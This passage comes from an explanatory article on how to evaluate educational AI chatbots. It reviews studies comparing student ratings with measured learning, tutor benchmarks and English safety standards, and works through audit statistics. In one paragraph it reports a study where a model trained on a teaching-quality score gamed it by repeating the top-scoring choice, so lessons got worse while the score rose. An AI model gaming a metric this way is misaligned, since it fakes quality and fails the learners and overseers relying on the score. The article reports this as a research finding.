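Suppose a student acts on three of the four sentences in a comment and gets two of those three right. The relevance score is 75% and the success score is 67%.

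GPT-4.1 also checked each comment against eight standards of good teaching, such as whether it located the mistake, withheld the answer and made the next step clear. The two tutors performed similarly, and both met each standard in at least 88% of comments. Their relevance scores differed more, averaging between 64% and 74% on the five assignments in 2024 and between 81% and 86% in 2025. Success improved reliably only on the first two assignments. Different students took the course each year, so the new instructions may not explain the whole difference.

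Students could rate each comment, and did so for about 38% of submissions. The researchers counted the two best ratings, "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed", as helpful. Comments with higher relevance and success scores were more likely to be rated helpful. If students rated half of the comments they ignored as helpful, the researchers' model would predict a helpful rating for about 60% of comments in which every sentence influenced the edit. Among the teaching standards, only correct and relevant guidance was reliably linked to higher ratings.

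One reason is that nearly all the comments met the standards, so there was little variation to explain why students liked some more than others. Students can also see whether a comment helped them make progress, but they may not notice that it was a well-chosen hint. The rating scale also mentions fixing the code, which partly builds in the link between ratings and successful edits.

The two scores' advantage over the teaching standards is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The scores were more consistent predictors, but a model based on them fitted the ratings no better than one based on the standards. Both models improved very little on one that used neither the scores nor the standards (pseudo-R² of 0.0047 and 0.0048, where 0 means no improvement). Whether a student finds a comment helpful must depend mostly on other things, perhaps the difficulty of the problem or what the student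 already knows.

Students can also find a comment helpful without learning from it. About 6% of the comments in autumn 2024 gave away the answer. Students correctly applied 68% of the sentences they used from these comments, compared with 51% for comments that withheld the answer. The researchers suspect that students copied the answers. A student who pastes in the right line can truthfully tick "helpful, all fixed" and still be unable to write that line the following week. The study did not test students later, and the researchers do not claim that the ratings measure learning.

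### Four kinds of feedback on the same problems

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 400 American adults gave ratings and then took a test. They were recruited online, and their average age was about 40. All had failed a screening question that asked for an equation describing a fence with one side missing.

The participants practised on three similar problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing surrounds a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, they got one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

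- The first group saw only the correct equation.
- The second group also saw a prewritten explanation and a diagram.
- The third group saw all of this and, after a mistake, a few sentences about their own error, which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot.
- The fourth group discussed each problem with a Socratic tutor, also Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked guiding questions and revealed the answer only if six replies had not been enough.

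Participants then rated the feedback and the session on six-point scales before taking a test without help. Three test questions were harder versions of the practice problems. A "challenge" question combined several skills, including one the session had not taught.

| Feedback | "Helpful" (of 6) | "Prepared me well" (of 6) | Score on practised skills | Score on challenge question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
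| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 46% |
| Prewritten explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 41% |
| Prewritten and personalised explanation | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 36% |
| Socratic tutoring | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 42% |

Students rated Socratic tutoring highest, and those who received it also scored highest on the practised skills. They scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two explanation groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). This advantage did not extend to the challenge question.

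Personalised explanations, by contrast, were popular but had no visible learning benefit. Participants rated them well above the correct answer alone (4.77 against 4.18), a gap too large to put down to chance, but scored about the same on the practised skills. They scored lower on the challenge question, though that difference could be due to chance. A university that relied on ratings would have chosen the best of the four versions, but it would also have paid for personalised explanations with no visible gain in learning over the correct answer alone.

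Asher and colleagues had expected Socratic tutoring to bring no benefit and to feel more burdensome. It took nearly twice as long as the explanations (13.3 minutes, against about 7), but participants found it less frustrating. Students in the cybersecurity course described earlier complained about hints, but their tutor had no access to the solutions. The Socratic tutor had the correct equation and eventually gave it, and it guided participants to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes. People may object more to making no progress than to being questioned.

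### What a correlation of 0.26 means

The averages in the table describe groups. To see whether the individuals who liked the feedback also did better, Asher and colleagues' supplement gives correlations across all 400 participants:

| Known before the test | Practised skills | Missing-side question | Challenge question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the feedback helpful | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Felt well prepared | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
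| Found the session frustrating | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Practice problems right at the first attempt | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Helpfulness ratings and scores on the practised skills had a correlation of 0.26, so they shared about 7% of their variance (0.26 × 0.26 = 0.068). For the challenge question, the figure is 1.4%.

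If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, then of two participants picked at random, the one who rated the feedback higher will also have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ratings therefore give some information about learning, but not enough to tell whether a particular person has learned anything.

Even this modest link may exist partly because people who are doing well view the feedback more favourably. The number of practice problems that participants solved at the first attempt predicted their scores much better than their ratings did, accounting for 34% of the variance. Among people with the same number of first-attempt successes, the correlation between helpfulness ratings and scores on the practised skills would fall from 0.26 to about 0.15, or 2% of variance, so the ratings add very little to a prediction based on practice results.

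The helpfulness rating was a single question and the test had only three questions on the practised skills, so both measures are noisy, which lowers the correlation between them. The test also measured how much people knew at the end rather than how much they gained, which further obscures how ratings relate to learning. In the Socratic group, each problem solved at the first attempt was associated with a test score 0.70 standard deviations higher, but with a feeling of being prepared only 0.14 higher. For each mistake corrected with the tutor's help, the figures were 0.41 and 0.28. The difference between 0.14 and 0.28 could be chance, but a real difference would make sense, since people who could already solve a problem have less reason to credit the session.

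### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench*, published in September 2026, is far larger and closer to ordinary studying. Handshake AI funded the research, invited students through its platform and paid them $50 per session. In summer 2026, 2,383 participants prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate and business schools. They took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, briefly reviewed their mistakes, spent an hour on an assigned activity and took a second test with new questions. For that hour, some worked with one of 13 AI tutors in a text chat, some worked with an expert human tutor on a video call, and the control group watched unrelated videos.

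After adjustment for starting scores, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. Human tutoring raised them by 7.04 points more than the videos did.

The researchers counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them fell within a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation of students' learning gains. That margin was about 4.1 points either way, or roughly one question. In the comparison designed for this test, AI tutoring came out 0.58 points lower, with an interval from 2.18 points lower to 1.03 points higher, so the two were statistically equivalent.

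The equivalence between AI and human tutoring holds for both subjects together and, in the main analysis, for mathematics. It does not hold for verbal reasoning alone, because the interval extended to 4.31 points in favour of human tutors. The human tutoring sample was also small, with 140 sessions and nine tutors per subject. The result is much firmer for AI tutoring compared with no tutoring, but it does not show that talking to a chatbot is more effective than an hour of practice questions, since no group practised alone.

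Before the second test, students in the AI groups rated, from 1 to 5, how much the chat with their tutor had helped them learn. This rating is close to a measure of satisfaction, and all 2,139 AI sessions have one. The paper does not report how the ratings correlate with individual learning gains, although the researchers have released the data needed to calculate this.

The best-rated tutor averaged 4.33 for helpfulness, significantly more than six of the other eleven in the combined comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 3.73. But there was no detectable difference in how much the twelve tutors' students learned. Students may have based their ratings on qualities that matter little for test scores, such as style. It is also possible that students did learn more from some tutors, but that about 160 sessions per tutor were too few to show it.

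A more basic problem with asking students how much a tutor helped is that they can improve without one. The control group gained 7.8 points between tests without any tutoring, perhaps from reviewing their mistakes and getting used to the format, so more than half of the typical gain with an AI tutor would have happened anyway. A student who does better the second time has no way of knowing this and may well give the tutor all the credit.

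Students could also press a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer. They disputed 523 of 21,769 answers in mathematics (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 in verbal reasoning (0.5%). The disputes seem somewhat informative, since in mathematics the tutors whose practice problems expert reviewers preferred also tended to receive fewer disputes. A complaint about a specific answer may be more useful than an overall rating because the student has just worked on the problem.

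In mathematics, students who correctly answered ten more practice problems at the first attempt during the hour gained about 5.6 points more, after adjustment for their starting score. The link in verbal reasoning was weaker and could be due to chance. Stronger students may solve more problems, so this does not prove that the extra practice caused the larger gains.

### Better practice and worse exams in Turkey

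The best-known case of students' approval not matching what they learned is an experiment with GPT-4 in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues released it as a working paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2024, and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in the 2023–24 school year, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*.

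Each session reviewed mathematics the students had already covered. They first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group could also use "GPT Base", a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. A second group could also use "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to help students find the answer without giving it away. A third group had no AI. Everyone then sat an exam alone, with no resources.

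| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If students without AI had scored 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, GPT Base students would have scored about 44 and 25, and GPT Tutor students about 68 and 30.

Students with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them. But they did not notice any loss in learning, according to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* likewise describes a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an account from the lead researcher's business school, adds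 that even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

Students would probably have rated both chatbots very highly if surveyed at the end of the practice phase. They had just solved more problems than usual and had not yet found out that they could not do so alone.

The experiment used GPT-4, which made mistakes in school mathematics that current models rarely make, so the part of the harm that came from students copying flawed answers should shrink. Students may still copy as much, though. A model that is always right gives them even better practice scores and even less reason to work through the problem, so the gap between how well practice seems to go and what they retain could grow.

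GPT Tutor avoided the harm GPT Base caused, but its students did no better in the exam than those with only notes and a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. Like satisfaction, practice scores earned with AI are therefore a poor measure of learning.

### How well students judge their own understanding

Not every study finds that students who use AI overestimate themselves. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) followed engineering students at the University of Tehran through a four-week summer course in probability and statistics. One group practised without AI, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used it after training in how to ask for hints and check answers. All students took the quizzes, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz, without help.

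On the fourth and last practice assignment, students who used the chatbot freely had the highest average, 66%, compared with 52% for those who used it in the guided way. But on the quiz about the same topic, the free-use group averaged 57% and the guided group averaged 73%.

The students also rated their own understanding of the whole course. These ratings correlated with final exam results at 0.90 in the guided group, 0.75 in the group without AI and only 0.25 in the free-use group. The free-use students seem to have been poor judges of what they knew, but on average they underestimated it, rating their understanding about 8 points below their exam results, while those without AI rated theirs about 8 points above.

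These figures come from 37 students, about a dozen per group. With so few, the true correlation in the free-use group could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7. The researchers did not assign students at random, and they moved four students between the two AI groups according to how they had used the chatbot. Careful students may be more likely both to use AI in a guided way and to judge themselves accurately.

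Unrestricted chatbot use could still plausibly make it harder for students to judge what they understand. They normally find this out by trying a problem and seeing where they get stuck. If a chatbot supplies the next step each time, they lose that signal and can overestimate or underestimate their understanding.

### AI and human feedback across many studies

In their meta-analysis *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) found no significant overall difference in learning outcomes between students who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback.

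Students' perceptions of AI and human feedback did not differ significantly either. Claire Labs' *How does AI compare to human feedback?*, a summary of the meta-analysis, gives the difference as −0.20 standard deviations, meaning that students viewed AI feedback slightly less favourably. The 95% confidence interval (−0.67 to 0.27) includes both a considerable preference for human feedback and a small preference for AI, so the result does not prove that students see the two as equal.

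The studies' results also varied widely. Among those on language and writing, heterogeneity was 95%, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of such results is a poor guide to any one chatbot or course. Some of the variation in students' perceptions may come from whether they knew who wrote the feedback, since knowing the source lowered ratings of AI feedback in the experiments described earlier.

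The two results together can't show that students learn more when they approve of the feedback. Suppose that in half of the studies students preferred the AI feedback but learned less from it, and in the other half they disliked it but learned more. Both averages would be close to zero, even though approval and learning moved in opposite directions in every study. Settling the question requires measuring both in the same students, which *StudentBench* and the fencing experiment are among the few studies to have done.

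### When approval and learning agree

Students' ratings are most likely to match what they learn when they have to produce the answer themselves and can see whether they succeeded. In the Socratic dialogue group, participants who corrected more of their mistakes found the session more interesting and less frustrating, and also did better on the test. Their good ratings were partly a reaction to something they had learned to do.

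Students' ratings don't match what they learn when the chatbot does the work that the exam will later require of them. The GPT Base students in Turkey and the programmers who copied a revealed answer both got what they wanted at the time. The mismatch is less harmful when students value something that doesn't affect their test results, such as an explanation written specially for them. Their ratings are then misleading, but they learn as much as they would have otherwise.

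Students usually rate a chatbot while they still have access to it, but they take the exam without it. Ratings collected after the exam might be more realistic, because students would know by then what they could do alone. None of these studies compared ratings from before and after the exam, so this remains a guess.

Finally, students can approve of a tutor and hardly use it. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers, in 18 American middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The effect on standardised tests was small, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment stepped in after every mistake without being asked, which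 may explain its better results as much as anything it said.

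## How to evaluate an educational chatbot

A university or school can evaluate a chatbot over one term with five measures. Expert marking comes first because it can show quickly that a chatbot is unfit to use. The questionnaire comes last because its results are hard to interpret without the other four.

| Step | Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts mark a random sample of real answers for accuracy | How often is the chatbot wrong? |
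| 2 | The same experts mark the correct answers for adequacy | How often is a correct answer also complete, relevant and at the right level? |
| 3 | Students take a test without AI, alongside a comparison group | Do they learn more than they would have otherwise? |
| 4 | Staff check usage records for every enrolled student | Who uses the chatbot, and who has stopped? |
| 5 | Students answer separate questions on usefulness, trust, errors and support | What do they value, and what bothers them? |

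The calculations below use an invented first-year course with 120 students, whose chatbot gave 800 answers in a term.

### Marking real answers for accuracy

The answers should come from the chatbot's logs, because test questions written by teachers tend to be clearer than students' own. Software picks 200 of the 800 answers at random, and a subject expert marks each one after reading the student's question and earlier messages. A second expert independently marks at least 50 of them, since one person will overlook some errors. The two experts should agree beforehand whether a partly accurate answer counts as wrong.

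If 10 of the 200 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 9.0%. This is the Wilson interval, which suits small percentages better than the usual "plus or minus" margin. Over the whole term, the chatbot probably gave about 40 wrong answers, but the true number could plausibly be from 22 to 72. In a larger course, marking 800 answers instead of 200 would halve the width of the interval, making it about 3.7 to 6.7% for the same error rate. Even if none of the 200 answers were wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

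A button for reporting errors can't replace this audit, because reports alone don't show what share of errors went unreported. Suppose students sent in six correct reports during the term. The chatbot made about 40 errors if students reported 15% of them, as in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, but only 12 if they reported half. The audit's estimate of 40 errors implies that students reported about 15% (or between 8% and 27%, given the interval). Reports are still worth collecting because each one identifies a particular fault that staff can fix.

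### Marking adequacy separately

The experts then mark the 190 correct answers for adequacy. Suppose 38 of them are inadequate, for example because they use a method the course doesn't teach. The chatbot is then 95% accurate, but only 152 of its 200 answers (76%) are both correct and adequate. A single quality score would not separate the two problems, which have different remedies. Wrong answers may require a stronger model, while answers that don't fit the course may require only better course materials.

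If the chatbot is instructed to give hints, experts shouldn't mark it down for withholding the solution. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) gives a better criterion: "Is it clear from the tutor's feedback what the student should do next?"

### Testing students without the chatbot

The two unaided tests, before and after study, should be equally hard but use different questions. *StudentBench* randomly varied which version students took first, so that higher scores on an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning. The comparison group should study for the same amount of time with whatever students would normally use, which may include a general-purpose chatbot.

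Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, provide a practical model. They randomly assigned English pupils in Years 9 and 10 to either an AI tutoring platform called Medly or ordinary revision. Both groups were to spend about 30 minutes a week on a science topic they had already covered. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 and the comparison group 11.39, adjusted for earlier scores, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

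Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 (30.7%) did not take the second. The dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%), which could have distorted the result. Medly also paid for the evaluation, although a separate organisation carried it out.

Evaluators should compare everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the alternative, including those who hardly used it. When the Medly evaluators counted only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions, the apparent benefit grew as the minimum rose. But keener pupils answer more questions and would probably have done better anyway.

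Most single courses have too few students for a conclusive evaluation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, an evaluator needs about 175 students per group. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first test reduces this to about 90 per group. A smaller course can have half the class use the chatbot for one topic and the other half use it for the next, so that every student studies both with and without it. It can also pool its results with those of similar courses.

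### Counting the students who stopped

Usage records should start from the list of enrolled students. In a hypothetical course of 120 students, 90 try the chatbot and 48 still use it in the last three weeks. Forty of those 48 answer the questionnaire, and 34 say they are satisfied. The instructors could advertise 85% satisfaction, but those 34 students are only 28% of the class.

The 42 students who stopped should get one question about why, with options such as wrong answers, answers that didn't fit the course, no need for help, a preference for another AI tool or for asking people, and technical trouble. Technical trouble is worth including because the clearest practical problem teachers reported in the Medly trial was getting pupils logged in, especially on phones. Surveys came back from only six of the 39 teacher trials, so it is unclear how common this problem was.

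The records should also include the model, the chatbot's instructions and the time each reply took. In *StudentBench*, the AI tutors' typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds. In mathematics, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, and more messages were associated with more correct practice. This doesn't prove that speed improves learning, but students may stop using a slow chatbot even if its answers are good.

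### Questions that separate approval from complaint

Many questionnaires include an item such as "Overall, I am satisfied with the chatbot." A student may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. More specific items could look like this:

| What it measures | Sample item | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | "In the past two weeks, the chatbot helped me with something I was stuck on." | Never, once, several times |
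| Usefulness compared with alternatives | "Compared with what I would otherwise use for this course, the chatbot is…" | Much worse to much better |
| Trust | "I would use a fact or formula from the chatbot in my work without checking it." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| Noticed errors | "In the past two weeks, how many of its answers did you find to be wrong?" | None, 1, 2–3, 4 or more, I can't tell |
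| Adequacy | "How often was an answer correct, as far as you know, but no use for this course?" | Never to very often |
| Feeling supported | "When I was struggling, the chatbot's replies made me feel supported." | 1 to 5, or "I wasn't struggling" |
| Importance of contact | "Would you want the chatbot to be more personal?" | More, less, no change |

"I can't tell" is an important option in the item on errors because a beginner who ticks "none" may have failed to recognise them. The last item distinguishes students who are bothered that the chatbot is a machine from those who only describe it as one.

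Suppose the 40 respondents, 34 of whom are satisfied, also answer these items, which provide information that the satisfaction item doesn't. 31 say the chatbot has helped them when they were stuck, 13 have found at least one wrong answer, and 12 can't tell whether they have. So at least 7 students are satisfied despite having noticed an error. More worryingly, 21 would use a fact or formula without checking it, although one answer in 20 was wrong in the audit.

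A short rating after each reply can supplement the questionnaire. The rating options in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* distinguished feedback that was "not helpful but made sense" from feedback that was misleading or wrong. But students often skip such ratings, so evaluators also need to audit the replies.

### What tutor benchmarks test

Before a course has any logs, staff may have little evidence except benchmarks, which test models on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks for tutors cover more than solving problems.

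*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim et al., 2025) uses seven tasks to test whether a model can solve mathematics problems, find a student's mistake and write a helpful next reply. A small scoring model trained on teaching examples compares each reply with a real teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems, but its replies were rated above the teachers' only 6% of the time. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a model tuned for teaching, solved 94%, and its replies were rated higher 64% of the time. The scoring model is also fallible, since in a separate check it rated an expert teacher's reply above a novice's in 84% of pairs.

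*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,490 situations across six science and mathematics subjects. In each, a tutor must explain something again, assess a student's work or give a hint. More than half include images, such as photographs of handwriting. Experts wrote 3 to 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each situation, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, applies them.

A reply earns 5 points for meeting an important criterion and 1 for a minor one, and loses 5 for a serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the student should get a hint. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible points. If a hint is graded on one important criterion and three minor ones, the maximum is 8, and a reply that meets all four but gives away the answer scores (8 − 5) / 8, or 37.5%.

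TutorBench scores are not accuracy rates, because many criteria concern style or examples rather than facts, and because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only situations in which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. Muse Spark leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *TutorBench* with 68.55%, ahead of the next model's 56.62%, but its score does not mean that 31% of its answers are wrong.

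The third benchmark, MRBench, by Maurya and colleagues, contains 192 mathematics conversations that stop just after a student makes a mistake or seems confused. Annotators labelled replies from seven language models and from human tutors for eight qualities, including whether the reply located the mistake, gave guidance, sounded encouraging and seemed human. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have teaching experience.

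Using AI to apply such labels is risky. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* reports that one judging model's labels on MRBench correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human labels. TutorBench's AI judge did better, agreeing with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78 against 0.75). TutorBench's criteria are specific to each situation, which probably makes them easier to apply. A university that wants AI to mark its audit should first compare the AI's marks with those of its own experts.

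### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the three benchmarks has a real student who reads the reply, acts on it and later takes a test. They don't include a particular course's materials, and they can't show whether students keep using a tutor. MathTutorBench has no conversations longer than ten turns, and Macina and colleagues deliberately left out building rapport with less engaged students. TutorBench and MRBench cover tone, but they measure how a judge rates a reply, not whether a student feels supported. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) adds a test of how tutors respond to students with challenging behaviour.

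Good teaching scores also don't guarantee more learning. In *StudentBench*, some models that scored poorly on teaching skill still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors.

Training a chatbot to score well on a measure of teaching quality can make it worse. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, designed a measure of how well each activity in a five-part lesson suited the student. They trained a model to correct the lessons that scored lowest. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which version they were judging, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in every activity. Each activity looked suitable on its own, but the lesson no longer progressed as the student learned.

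Instructors can write a small benchmark from past students' questions. *CSTutorBench* (2026) has 17 questions about a block-based programming course, and the accuracy of 11 models on them ranged from 41% to 94%. Model size was a poor guide to overall quality. One model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77%, while another with 30 billion scored 52%. Seventeen questions are too few to rank models precisely, but they can show that a model gives wrong answers about how the course's software works.

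### What official standards require

England has unusually detailed official guidance in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026. They are mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. Several of them bear directly on an evaluation:

- Suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and test new versions before release.
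- Products should keep records of prompts and replies, and report how long each learner uses them and how often learners ask them to do the thinking.
- By default, products should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.
- Products should not flatter users or show unjustified confidence.
- Suppliers should have a formal complaints procedure.

The department expects a product to "consistently perform as intended", but the standards set no maximum error rate, so a school still has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

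A safety certificate would not be enough to evaluate an educational chatbot either. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education (DfE) plans to certify that products meet safety requirements, and could make participation compulsory if few companies join. The proposals, published in November 2026, cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

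Schools can't yet rely on suppliers' evidence of learning. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate". In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute warned that existing certification schemes rely heavily on the companies' own documents. When schools ask suppliers for evidence, they should therefore request the marked answers and test results as well as the summary.

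### How many errors beginners can tolerate

The same error rate is more harmful to beginners because they notice fewer of the errors. Suppose each student receives 40 answers in a term and 5%, or two, are wrong. Advanced students who notice 75% of errors will miss an average of 0.5 each, while beginners who notice 15% will miss 1.7. The chatbot would need an error rate of about 1.5% for beginners to miss as few errors as the advanced students.

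Some teachers may consider this too strict. Students who lose access to a course chatbot may turn to a general-purpose one with less information about the course, or get no help at all. It also makes sense to set separate limits for minor and serious errors, because a rounding slip is usually less serious than a wrong drug dose in a nursing course. A general warning that the chatbot may be wrong is no substitute for these limits, because it can also make students reject correct answers.

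Staff should set a limit on the error rate before they see the results, and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. With a limit of 5% and a sample of 200, the chatbot could make at most three errors. The chatbot in the invented course made ten, so it would fail.

### Whether to aim for emotional connection

MRBench and the English standards conflict on whether a chatbot should seem human. Maurya and colleagues count human-likeness as desirable because they believe students need to feel a connection with their tutor. The Department for Education expects products not to use phrases such as "I think", have names or avatars that suggest a person, or try to form personal relationships. A chatbot could lose marks on the benchmark for the impersonal wording the standards require.

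The case for the department's position is strongest for children, especially since distressed adolescents were more likely to prefer a friend-like chatbot. Universities teach mostly adults, some of whom found an AI tutor's encouragement helpful even though they knew it came from a machine. But a more polite chatbot is not necessarily a better teacher. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies to the same student mistakes and found that more polite replies tended to get lower ratings for locating the mistake and guiding the student. The ratings did not cover how students felt.

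A reasonable compromise is to give students specific, respectful encouragement and measure whether they feel supported, without trying to maximise their attachment to the chatbot. If students say they miss human contact, the university can offer more time with teachers instead of a friendlier chatbot.

### When to send a student to a person

Students most clearly need human help when they are in distress. The English standards require products to detect signs such as mentions of self-harm, direct the learner to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead where appropriate. Bridget Phillipson, the Education Secretary, said the aim was that "pupils are directed to human support when that's what's needed", quoted in Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026).

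Alerts create work, however, and most may be false. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conversations involve serious distress, and the software catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980. Staff will receive about 218 alerts, of which only 18 are real. A school may accept this to avoid missing a pupil in danger, but it needs someone to read the alerts, including those sent at night.

Academic problems need simpler rules. A chatbot could refer a student to a teacher when it finds nothing relevant in the course materials, when the student has asked the same thing three times, or when the question is about marks, deadlines or cheating. An evaluation should check how many of these students got a reply from a person, and how soon.

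Tutors also worry about a lack of human oversight in the government's planned AI tutoring programme, as Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Evidence supports keeping people involved in tutoring pupils who need the most help. *Homework helper or AI tutor*, from Stanford University's SCALE, cites average gains of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations from tutoring and concludes that the evidence is strongest for live, human-led instruction. It suggests that AI-led tutors may provide useful extra practice.

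### Evaluating a tool that keeps changing

A large trial can take longer than a model stays in use. Harrison and colleagues call educational AI a "moving intervention" because the model, the instructions and the way teachers use it can all change before the results appear. They propose repeating short randomised trials, recording which version each one tested, and combining the results. However, a four-week trial is too short to show whether students remember what they learned, and every trial needs enough students to complete both tests.

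Some updates don't need a new trial. Harrison and colleagues point out that a product's teaching approach may change more slowly than its software. If a supplier replaces the model but the chatbot still gives hints in the same way, staff can rerun their fixed set of questions and mark a new sample of answers. Marking 200 answers at three minutes each takes ten hours. If the chatbot starts giving full solutions, the old test results no longer apply, even if the model is the same, as it was for the two chatbots in the Turkish experiment.
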